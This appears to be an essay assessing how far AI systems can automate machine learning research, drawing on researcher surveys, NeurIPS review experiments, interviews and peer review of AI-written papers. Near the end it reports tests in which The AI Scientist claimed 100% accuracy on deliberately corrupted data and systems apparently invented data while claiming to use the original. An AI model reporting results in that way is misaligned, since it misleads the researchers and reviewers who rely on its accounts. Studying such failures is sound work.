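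Google's researchers surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day, for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). On average, the scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent verifying AI output and a shift towards safer questions. Google sells AI to scientists, but it has little reason to overstate the backlog.

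A backlog of untested hypotheses could mean that either judgement or execution is scarce. A scientist might have 30 untested hypotheses because the lab can test only two a month, or because nobody can tell which 28 to throw away. Google DeepMind calls validation the bottleneck because tests are slow, and recommends more laboratories. The backlog should be easier to clear in machine learning, where tests run on computers, at least for experiments that need little compute. The tilt towards safer questions points more specifically to a shortage of judgement. The scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues favoured ideas that were likely to be true. If AI also makes safe projects quicker, scientists with that preference may get more done but choose worse questions.

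### How well people judge

If people's contribution is judgement, its quality matters. The best evidence of that quality in machine learning comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014, the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees independently review about a tenth of the submissions. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions.

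| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement if both had accepted papers at random | 39% | 35% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | About half | About half |

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. In 2014 they agreed to reject 101 papers and accept 22, and they split on the other 43. A paper accepted by one committee had a roughly even chance of being rejected by the other. The result in 2021 was nearly identical, which suggests that reviewing became neither much more arbitrary nor more consistent as the field grew.

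Agreement between committees doesn't show that either one was right. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with citations. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but they did find one among rejected papers that had later appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of worth. Still, the ability to identify poor work is useful. In the calculation with 100 ideas, the student gains most by rejecting weak ideas, because there are so many of them. If the student wrongly approved 10% of the weak ideas instead of 30%, the share of good ideas among those approved would rise from 11% to 27%.

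More recent reviews look similar. Bao and colleagues studied 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences from 2017 to 2025, many of them in computer science, and measured how often two reviewers preferred the same paper out of two. The reviewers agreed 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Reviewers judge finished papers, often in a few hours. Research judgement is harder because it comes before there are any results. On the other hand, a researcher choosing a project may think about it for weeks, knows what the group can do, and loses months if the choice is bad. Supervisors may therefore be better at choosing projects than committees are at choosing papers. But the experts who rated Stanford's AI proposals too highly were also judging ideas before there were results.

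If people judge ideas unevenly, a machine doesn't need to be very good to match them. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on their scientists' ratings, and 69% of the time it correctly predicted which of two ideas a biologist had rated as more novel. That is higher than the 61% agreement between reviewers, although the two figures come from different tasks. The result suggests that a model can learn at least part of what researchers call taste from examples. Bao and colleagues think it is harder to teach a model how a community changes its mind about what counts as a good idea. Because the model learned to predict ratings rather than results, it would also have learned the scientists' mistakes.

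A direct test would give a professor and an AI system the same 20 ideas to rank, and then carry out all 20. At 17 weeks each, that would take one student 340 weeks, which is probably why such tests are rare. If execution were ten times faster, it would take 34 weeks.

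## What surveys and interviews show academics have in mind

Researchers who hold different views of research should expect machines to take over its parts in a different order. Those who equate research with original insight should expect a machine to replicate a published study long before it contributes anything new, while those who see execution as most of the work should expect the two to happen fairly close together. ESPAI, a survey of authors at top venues, allows a rough check because respondents forecast when machines would be able to do several research tasks that need different amounts of originality. Interviews are better for learning the reasons behind such forecasts, and Field and colleagues asked their interviewees for them.

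### Forecasts from October 2023

Grace and colleagues emailed about 20,000 authors for the 2023 round and offered $50 for a questionnaire that they estimated would take 16 minutes. About 15% of those they reached took part. No respondent saw every question, and only around 250 people estimated when AI would be able to do any one task. Their estimates show what authors thought a year after ChatGPT appeared, before coding agents were in common use. AI Impacts has since run another round.

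Half of the respondents gave the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%.

That year may not match anyone's own forecast, and a few changed answers can move it a lot. Suppose 49 of 100 respondents were sure that a task was five years away and 51 were sure that it was 50 years away. The average would reach 50% only in year 50, but if two of the 51 switched to five years, it would reach 50% in year five. Real answers were spread more evenly, so the actual dates are steadier, but they still hide a lot of disagreement. Some people also answered "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years, so people convinced that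 machines will never have an original idea still count in the average.

Grace and colleagues' January 2024 preprint gave respondents' estimates of how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that AI could do the tasks they thought hardest. The journal version, published in October 2025, plots these milestones on a chart without giving the number of years for each. The table adds a fifth task, fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model a little further for a particular purpose.

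| Task | Years from 2023 | Year | What the machine starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open language model so that it scores better on a test | 5 or fewer | By 2028 | A one-sentence description and a chosen test |
| Replicate a published machine learning study | 12 | 2035 | The question and the method |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 | 2042 | A one-sentence question |
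| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 | 2045 | Nothing in particular |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 | 2050 | A list of famous problems |

The order roughly fits the insight view, since the dates get later as the machine has to contribute more that is new. AI systems have since proved new theorems, so the 22-year forecast is one of the easier ones to check.

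The size of the gaps fits that view less well. Replicating a study takes almost no originality, yet respondents put it 12 years away, nearly two thirds of the 19 years they allowed for a whole paper. In 2023 they evidently thought that execution itself was a large obstacle. This may now be the most outdated part of the forecast, given how much coding staff at frontier labs hand over to agents. If replication had become feasible in 2026 and the seven-year gap between the two tasks still held, the date for a whole paper would move from 2042 to 2033. This estimate is crude, because mostly different people dated the two tasks and the gap may not stay the same.

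Other answers show that a late date can be unrelated to originality. Respondents put wiring a new house 17 years away, later than replicating a study, although an electrician who follows the regulations needs no new ideas. They also expected a machine to write a bestselling novel and a Top 40 song within ten years. A novel or song has to be new in some sense but doesn't have to be correct. Respondents may have expected machines to struggle most when the output must be both, as with a theorem. That wouldn't explain the late date for house wiring, which they probably chose because robots were clumsy.

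### The date for their own job

Respondents estimated dates for the automation of four occupations as well as for the tasks, and put AI researcher last, after truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon. Grace and colleagues don't state the year for AI researcher in the text, but on their chart it falls between the solution of a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which respondents expected by 2050, and the automation of every human job, which they expected by 2116.

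Respondents expected machines to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics before machines could replace AI researchers, which appears to fit the insight view very well. But the same respondents gave 2047 as the date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. An AI researcher's work presumably consists of tasks, so the forecasts imply that machines could do everything an AI researcher does several years before they could do the job.

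The same inconsistency appears in all three surveys by Grace and colleagues up to 2023. Respondents give a date more than 60 years earlier when asked about all tasks than when asked about all occupations, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. People may think of an occupation as more than its tasks, or answering questions about particular jobs first may make them more cautious. The late date for AI researchers does not prove that respondents considered research especially hard to automate, because every occupation might get a late date. The comparison with surgeons is safer because both answers came from the same block of questions.

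The forecast for AI researchers also changed the most of the four. Among people who named years for fixed probabilities, the average forecast, excluding extreme answers, moved 22 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 35 years. The forecast for surgeons moved about six years earlier, and those for truck drivers and for publishable theorems barely moved.

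ChatGPT came out between the two rounds. It would have given respondents good reason to bring the date for AI researchers forward by two decades if they had thought that machines couldn't write working code, but little reason if they had thought that machines lacked the capacity for original insight. The unchanged forecast for theorems also fits this explanation, since that task requires the machine to find something worth proving. Alternatively, respondents may have had no settled opinion about their own job and answered according to the mood of the year. The change in the sample is an unlikely cause. The 2022 round covered only NeurIPS and ICML, but in 2023 respondents from those two conferences and the other respondents gave dates for AI researchers that differed by less than half a year.

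Grace and colleagues then asked people to name an existing occupation that would be among the last that machines could take over. They sorted the answers into the broad groups of O*NET, the occupational database that Epoch AI had found too coarse.

| Group of occupations | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
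| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Computer scientists named jobs like their own more often than any others, with jobs in the other sciences second. Both results fit the belief that research will be the last work to be automated. But the largest group was only about one in eight of the 774 people who answered this block of questions, or a somewhat larger share if some left this one blank. The previous questions had also asked about AI researchers, so respondents already had them in mind.

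Familiarity probably matters too. People know the awkward parts of their own job but only imagine other jobs, so a nurse might well expect nursing to be automated last. The categories also don't record reasons. An author who wrote "mathematician" may have been thinking of original insight, while one who wrote "AI researcher" may have reasoned that somebody must build the machines that replace everyone else. The arts came fifth, behind healthcare and management, where people usually cite trust, responsibility or physical care, and this counts a little against originality as the common reason.

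### What they thought had driven progress

Grace and colleagues also asked a question that bears more directly on ideas. They asked respondents to estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if the field had had only half as much of one of five inputs. The inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on larger training datasets, funding, and progress in AI algorithms.

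In the preprint, Grace and colleagues reported that respondents thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms least. Algorithms are the input closest to new ideas, so respondents who believed that insight drives the field should have ranked them near the top. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues kept the finding about computing costs but dropped the sentence about the two inputs that mattered least. In both versions, they stress that respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially.

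The ranking at the bottom is weak evidence because respondents' estimates for the five inputs were fairly close together. An unusual number of people also answered that progress would have fallen by exactly 0% or 100%, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that some misunderstood the question. In addition, "researcher effort" combines time spent debugging with time spent thinking.

More importantly, the question was about what makes AI systems more capable. An academic can believe that cheaper chips improved capabilities more than any idea did and still think only the ideas were research. The answers are evidence against the claim that original insight is the main source of progress, but they don't show what respondents would accept as a paper or thesis.

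### University authors and company authors

ESPAI's sample includes industry researchers as well as academics. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The 2023 results therefore lean more towards academic opinion than you would expect from a list of conference authors.

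The survey's few published comparisons of academic and industry respondents concern how advanced AI would turn out, not when it would arrive. Each respondent divided 100% probability among five possible outcomes of machines that could do every task. The typical industry respondent gave 12.75% to an extremely good outcome and 30% to one that was good on balance, while the typical academic gave 10% and 25%. Both gave 5% to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. On these questions at least, the two groups seem to hold similar views.

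No comparison by employer is given for forecasts of when machines will write a paper or AI researchers will be automated. Grace and colleagues provide only an indirect hint. They tested whether respondents' backgrounds, including industry or academic work, were associated with their beliefs about when machines would do every task or what would follow. Most background factors had no statistically significant association. The exceptions they name are gender, which was associated with expectations about outcomes, and region. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years sooner than the others did.

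This suggests that employer made no dramatic difference to forecasts about machines in general, but it doesn't show whether academics and company researchers disagree about research in particular. The industry authors in the sample are also not the people academics usually have in mind when they complain about hype. A company researcher who publishes at AAAI may work on advertising or medical images and may never have seen an unreleased model.

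### Twenty-five interviews in 2025

Seven of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed worked at a frontier lab (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic), and four others used to work at one. Only nine were academics, but each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, long enough for people to explain what they thought would be difficult for machines.

The 15 participants who separated ideation from execution included both optimists and sceptics, and they often expected ideation to be harder for machines, though for different reasons. Many said that machines lacked creativity, which is close to the insight view. Two thought the difficulty was validation, because machines can already produce plenty of ideas but have trouble telling the good ones from the bad. This is the view that judgement is scarce. A researcher at a frontier lab made a similar point without pessimism, saying that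 a model has to be able to rank its own answers before it can improve itself, and that models had only recently become able to rank them.

So the distinction between ideation and execution does not by itself lead to a late forecast. People who make it agree on where the difficulty lies but disagree on how great it is. Participants most often named a different constraint, computing power. Eleven mentioned it, and some of them thought companies could solve the problem by building more.

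Field and colleagues also sorted participants by whether they saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research or major obstacles. Most researchers at frontier labs saw a clear path that needed only steady improvement. Academics' views varied more, and more of them thought a conceptual breakthrough was still missing. This is the best direct evidence that the insight view affects academics' forecasts.

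But the academics disagreed. One professor described AI research as a search through all the decisions that affect a model, from its settings to the way it is trained. The professor thought that, with enough computing power and deliberate effort, a machine could run that search and keep improving the result. "I don't see any obstacle to automating them", the professor said, and Field and colleagues add in brackets that this refers to doing the work of a PhD student. Narayanan criticized such a process as glorified hyperparameter search, but the professor considered much the same process to be most of what researchers do.

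A second professor, who works in China, called coding the key milestone, saying that a model that can generate 10,000 lines of entirely correct code can rewrite most of PyTorch. The professor expected companies to try to remove humans from the process once humans became the bottleneck, and worried that researchers would become irrelevant. The study included only three professors, too few for a meaningful percentage, but these two show that being a professor doesn't necessarily mean holding the insight view.

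A PhD student at Stanford stated that view most clearly. The student doubted that current language models could do "hard ideation", meaning coming up with ideas that shift a paradigm rather than simple ones that anyone in the field could pick up. The student argued that paradigm-shifting ideas need deeper intelligence than brainstorming does, and that it is hard to train or test a machine on them because often nobody can tell in advance that an idea will change the field. The student also said that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, while the valuable ideas are the exceptions.

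Yet when asked which milestones would show that AI was making a serious contribution, the same student named some that sound like hard ideation. One was an AI system that proposes a new idea for the next paradigm in post-training (adapting a model after its long first training) and verifies that it works at a scale of 30 billion. Another was a significantly more efficient method of pre-training. The student added, "I expect that to happen within the next one or two years", which means by about September 2027, counting from the interview.

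There are several ways to reconcile the two statements. The student's doubts were about the models of 2025, and models might have improved enough two years later. The prediction may also have referred only to more efficient pre-training, which a system could perhaps achieve by trying many variations. Or the student may have considered a new post-training method an important idea but not a paradigm-shifting one, despite using the same word for both. In each case, an academic who believes that original insight is the hard part expected AI to make non-trivial research contributions soon.

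The student's test also differs from academic research in the compute it requires. University groups struggle to train models with even a fraction of 30 billion parameters, and a machine that had an excellent idea and tested it in a small-compute experiment would not have met this milestone. Even academics may be imagining research inside a company when they think about automated research.

### Who took part and who sorted the answers

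Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited. They recruited seven through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) or automated AI research, eight through conference workshops on related themes, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Some contacts came from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a programme that also funded the study. The interviewers asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, which helped bring in sceptics.

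Even so, all these routes favour academics who were already interested in the subject. A professor who proves theorems about optimisation and has never thought about automated research had hardly any chance of being invited. Many academics are like this, and they may hold the insight view more firmly than anyone in the sample because nobody has asked them to defend it. The nine academics are better evidence of which opinions exist in universities than of how common each is.

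The way the answers were sorted adds another uncertainty. The first author alone read the transcripts and identified the themes, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. For the charts that place participants in categories, including the one on clear paths and major obstacles, Field and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the transcripts one at a time and classify each person's position, with the option of answering that it was unsure. The difference between academics and company staff thus depends on a model's reading of 20-odd conversations, in which people often qualified what they said.

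Such counts can vary even within one paper. Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of 25 participants expected the most capable research systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. In the results, they report that half of the 20 people who addressed the question clearly expected companies to keep such systems internal. The two counts may use different criteria, but they could give readers different impressions. The individual quotations are more reliable than the totals, and participants could review theirs before publication.

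### Why academics might give later dates

If academics do expect automated research later than people at frontier labs, the insight view would explain the difference. But participants offered other explanations, and most of these would account for it even if academics had no particular theory of research.

Academics are sceptical by habit. The professor who saw no obstacle to automation called this cultural and said "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Decades of broken promises about AI have encouraged the habit, as has peer review, which rewards finding faults. A PhD student said academics who bring up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a frontier lab thought academics feared losing funding if they discussed such things.

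Fear of ridicule should matter less in an anonymous questionnaire, and respondents to one were not very dismissive. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that, once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The typical answer was about an even chance, the same as in 2016 and 2022. But 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, so respondents were quite ready to doubt other people's opinions.

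Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or of citations on the date by which researchers expected machines to do every task, although each comparison had only about 200 people. If universities trained people to be sceptical, those with longer in the field might have given later dates. Culture may still matter outside universities. A few of Field and colleagues' participants with experience in Chinese AI circles reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier dates given by ESPAI respondents educated in Asia, unless people expect the machines fairly soon but doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow.

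Academics' distance from the newest systems better explains how forecasts have changed. A former frontier lab researcher said that people inside the labs could compare the present with two and four years earlier, and remembered earlier arguments that had proved false. Academics see a model when the company releases it. If they judge by what they can use, their forecasts should jump after a striking release, and the 22-year shift in the forecast date for automating AI researchers looks like such a jump. Many ESPAI respondents also hadn't thought much about the subject, and only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when machines would do every task.

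Academics have since experienced automated execution directly through coding agents, so the distance is probably smaller than in 2023. It could grow again if companies keep their best research systems to themselves, as many interviewees expected them to.

Participants at the labs also said that strong believers in advanced AI often leave universities to join them, in which case the difference in opinion would exist before anyone saw an unreleased model. The four former lab researchers might have helped to show whether joining a lab changes people's views, but their opinions on the path to automation were mixed, and four people are too few to support either explanation. Settling the question would take a study that asked PhD students for their forecasts before they chose a job and again two years later. Sceptics in the sample added that frontier labs depend on investors and have reason to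 exaggerate, so the lab forecasts may be too early rather than the academic ones too late.

None of this rules out the insight view as a cause. Academics who saw major obstacles did tend to mention conceptual breakthroughs, as the view predicts. But someone who is sceptical out of habit might give an interviewer the same reason, because a lack of original ideas is a respectable objection that is hard to refute with a benchmark score. It would help to know whether academics who believe ideation is the hard part changed their forecast dates after 2023 as much as everyone else did. The ESPAI answers can't show this because respondents never had to say which part of research they thought was hard.

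In the published results, the wording of the questions had a larger effect than any difference between employers. When people were asked for the year in which machines would have an even chance of doing every task, their answers averaged 17 years away. When they were asked for the chance of this happening within a given number of years, their answers implied an average of 34 years. Grace and colleagues say they don't know whether either is more accurate. The 19-year figure for a machine learning paper combines answers to both versions, so it may partly reflect how the question was asked rather than what academics think about research.

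## How academics judged machine learning papers produced by AI systems

ESPAI respondents in 2023 expected it to take about 19 years for a machine to be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. Within a year, developers had built systems that wrote complete papers, and in 2025 they began submitting some of these papers to peer review. Reviewers' decisions show more directly than forecasts what academics accept as research. But the strength of this evidence depends on how much people helped with the paper, how selective the venue was and what the reviewers could check.

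### An accepted paper that its developers withdrew

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI developed with university researchers, works in four phases. It first proposes ideas and discards any that are too similar to existing papers. It then writes code and runs experiments, trying several versions at once, repairing some that crash and building the next stage on the most promising one. Next, it writes up its notes and plots as a conference paper. Finally, an automated reviewer scores the paper.

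The developers submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, usually for preliminary work. This one, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, invited studies of the limits of deep learning, including failed ideas. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. The organisers had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

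One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The successful paper tested a new training penalty meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that it didn't help. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the developers had decided in advance to withdraw any paper that passed. The organisers therefore skipped the final stage of review, in which they could in theory have rejected the successful paper.

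People gave the system only the workshop's broad theme and did not edit the papers. They filtered its output at each stage, checking whether the ideas suited the workshop, whether the code ran and implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was correct. The developers argue that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, but among others and at greater total cost. That is true, but somebody still had to choose which three to submit, and that takes research judgement, just as it does when a supervisor picks the best of a student's drafts.

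The workshop accepted one of the system's three papers. At its 70% acceptance rate, three average papers would produce about two acceptances, although one or none would happen by chance about one time in five. The developers also reviewed the papers as if for the main ICLR conference and would have accepted none of them. They list naive ideas, incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations among the system's common faults. In one case it credited the LSTM, a network design that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow.

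In March 2026 the journal Nature published an article about the system. Its human developers wrote the article, so its publication does not mean that Nature accepted research by an AI. Scientific American notes that the team's contribution was the pipeline coordinating existing language models. A reviewer at Nature could consider the pipeline important engineering and still have a low opinion of the papers it produces.

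The article also predicts that future versions will be substantially better, because the developers' automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers written with each successive generation of language model. On ICLR papers from 2025, the automated reviewer matched the conference's decisions about as well as human reviewers match one another. However, it would have accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected, while the human reviewers used for comparison wrongly accepted 17%. The rising trend may well be real, but a reviewer this lenient is a poor guide to how close the papers are to acceptance.

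### Carl's workshop papers and a paper at a main conference

Eliot Cowan built the first version of Carl, an AI system, when he had several final projects due for machine learning courses and found the work "quite systematic and repetitive". His company, Autoscience Institute, submitted four of Carl's papers to ICLR 2025 workshops, which accepted three. Undark reports that the reviewers did not know an AI system had written the papers.

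AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer-reviewed papers* (2025) reports that Carl's papers were accepted to ICLR's Tiny Papers track, which is for very short papers. ICLR's *Tiny Papers in 2025* (2025) says the track was originally meant to attract under-represented, under-resourced and budding researchers who might not yet be able to submit a full paper. In 2025 the organisers moved it into the workshops.

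Sakana AI, a competitor of Autoscience, points out that people wrote the related-work sections, polished the language, and fixed the citations and formatting in the papers by Autoscience's AI agent, Carl. It also reports that the reviewers on average recommended rejection, but that the track accepted the papers because it aims to be inclusive. Autoscience replies that Carl's acceptance rate was higher than Sakana AI's and that Carl's papers went through the final stage of review, according to Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*. The company also calls Sakana AI's workshop a niche venue for negative results.

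Three acceptances in four and one in three are too close to show which system is better. Sakana AI says such workshops typically accept 60 to 70% of papers, so they would have accepted two or three of four ordinary papers. Carl's later full-length paper, also for an ICLR workshop, is better evidence. Autoscience says people changed only its citations and formatting. The paper describes a small program that reads a language model's internal state early on and predicts with 93.1% accuracy whether the model will refuse a request.

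A third system, Zochi, reached a more selective venue. Its developer, Intology, reported in May 2025 that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted one of Zochi's papers for its main proceedings. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the conference's reviewers. Those replies can involve a lot of scientific argument, so Intology's claim is weaker than Sakana AI's in that respect.

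### Two researchers grade an agent's answer to their own question

Reviewers in these cases had no special knowledge of the question, and the developers chose which papers to send. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to avoid both problems. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. They then asked an author of each paper, who had spent months on the same question, to grade the agent's result like a conference submission.

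Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with open access to the web. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for graphics processors, and six days, including a one-day extension. The authors set the budgets at a level they thought sufficient. One agent had to find out whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its parameters. The other worked on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about rows in a table after reading some labelled examples. TabPFN can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from those examples, so the agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly.

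The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, rented processors, repaired machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents and asked for a more readable rewrite of the papers. Of the eleven collaborators who had answered a question about errors beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on ones they could not resolve. Agents had recently been much weaker. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on PaperBench, a test of replicating machine learning papers from scratch, the best agent in early 2025 scored 27% on a set of papers where people scored 41%.

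Both authors rejected the papers. They graded each criterion from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) and gave an overall score from 1 to 6.

| | Language model traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 2 |
| Significance | 2 | 2 |
| Originality | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected most to its reasoning. The agent had tested a handful of signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen confirmed from his own experience that the tested signals don't work, but he called the conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent instead recommended an alarm that used only the model's confidence. Nguyen thought this either repeated one earlier paper exactly or reproduced a fraction of another. The alarm beat rival methods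 on artificially altered data but did much worse on real data. He praised the paper's honesty about its limitations.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute found the methods in the other paper "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent studied five traits, including cheerful and verbose, without a principled reason for choosing them. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so the model could score well just by picking up vocabulary. By the paper's own headline result, changing the parameters worked no better than an existing method. Africa wanted to know what anyone could do with the new approach that they couldn't do already.

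Africa gave the paper 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark. It contained one finding that he had not seen in any public paper. Training a language model on narrow examples of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training a model only on the style of such examples changed how it wrote without making it give harmful answers. Africa still rejected the paper because the new parts, taken together, did not give an answer that mattered.

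According to the logs, the agents gave up on ideas too quickly. Both authors thought the agents' starting hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours based on small tests, with more than 100 hours left. The other agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Because the agents tried their most ambitious idea first, rejecting ideas hastily left them with their weakest ones.

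AI reviewers did not help the agents during the work. They raised many of the problems that Africa and Nguyen later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints and gave little sign of which mattered most. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. The agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Africa noticed that their hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as they discarded each one.

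Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of judgement and creative problem solving, but some of their co-authors see faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon a first approach. Someone who equates research with insight could say that the agents ran out of good ideas, while someone who thinks judgement is scarce could say that the agents misjudged how much evidence it takes to drop an idea. The logs fit the second explanation somewhat better, since the agents discarded ideas that the experts thought reasonable. Either way, the work failed during the experiments, after the agents had their first ideas. The distinction between ideation and execution describes this part of a project worst.

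The experiment has obvious weaknesses. It covers two papers, and both graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Several members of the core team, which includes Narayanan, are known for thinking that runaway AI progress is unlikely soon. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had no answer, which may have led them to negative results. No human researcher tried to answer the questions in six days, so a good PhD student's paper might have been rejected too. However, a second run of the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same faults, except that it spent its whole budget in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

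### A community of about 900 agents

Jeff Clune, one of the developers of The AI Scientist, imagines scientific communities of AI agents that build on their own discoveries, and he expects "the next major scientific revolution" to follow (UBC, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, 2026). Researchers tried something similar a few months later.

From August to November 2026, about 900 agents from 35 laboratories, some linked to Stanford, MIT and ETH Zurich, published 936 studies with code and data on the preprint site alphaXiv. The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes how the agents criticised one another's plans, publicly withdrew mistaken claims and treated negative results as equal to positive ones. One laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors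 and reviewers. Its reviewers re-ran the experiments, which human conference reviewers seldom have time to do, and caught errors that they would have missed by only reading the manuscript.

Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent preprints by people, without knowing who had written which.

| Score out of 10 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
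| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty of ideas | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance of results | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Which papers a reader prefers depends on how they weight the four criteria. The agents' papers have a higher plain average, 8.1 to 7.3, but the human papers scored 0.4 points higher for novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents introduced "far fewer novel concepts", which sounds like a larger gap than 0.4 points. The agents formulated their own hypotheses, but they often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. People set the general directions and the budgets, then had to work out which results deserved attention.

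AI judges, not academics, gave these scores. In the study by Bao and colleagues, automated judges did about as well as chance at telling which of two ideas a scientist thought more novel, so the small gap in novelty could be wrong in either direction. The large lead in rigour may partly reflect how the agents wrote, since AI judges can give higher scores for thorough documentation. Rigour is also easier to check than novelty, because somebody can run the code. Nguyen and Africa both found poorly designed experiments in papers that came with code for reproducing every result, so a study can be reproducible and still test the wrong thing.

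### What an acceptance is evidence of

Acceptance of an AI-generated paper could mean that the system did research in the same sense as a student whose paper is accepted. It could also mean that the venue's standards are low, or that reviewers respond more to how a paper reads than to what it adds.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Africa's unexpected finding suggests that agents can produce something new, at least in small pieces. The AI Scientist's workshop paper did not meet its own developers' standards for the main conference, and most of Carl's acceptances came from a track meant for beginners. The best reason to distrust presentation comes from tests of The AI Scientist and a similar system by Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues, as Undark reports. They added errors to a dataset so that a perfect score was impossible, but The AI Scientist sometimes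 reported 100% accuracy. Both systems also seemed to invent data at times while claiming to have used the original. A reviewer who reads only the paper is unlikely to notice this.

However, good writing does not explain every verdict. The papers that Nguyen and Africa rejected were badly written, scoring 2 and 1 out of 4 for clarity. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* quotes a critic of the papers at Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems were the main authors and reviewers. She found the papers she saw technically correct but "neither interesting nor important", and thought technical skill could mask poor judgement. Silvia Terragni, an engineer at Upwork, disagreed. She had asked ChatGPT for paper ideas based on her company's problems, and one of the ideas became one of the conference's top three papers.

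Four kinds of test would help to separate the explanations.

| Test | If the system did research | If the venue asks for little | If reviewers reward presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit all of a system's papers to a selective conference | It accepts about as many as from people | It accepts hardly any | It accepts the well-written ones |
| Re-run the code and read the logs | The findings hold | The findings mostly hold but are minor | Many findings fail |
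| Ask people who have studied the question | They learn something | They knew it already | They find faults that reviewers missed |
| Rewrite the text and keep the experiments | Scores barely change | Scores barely change | Scores change a lot |

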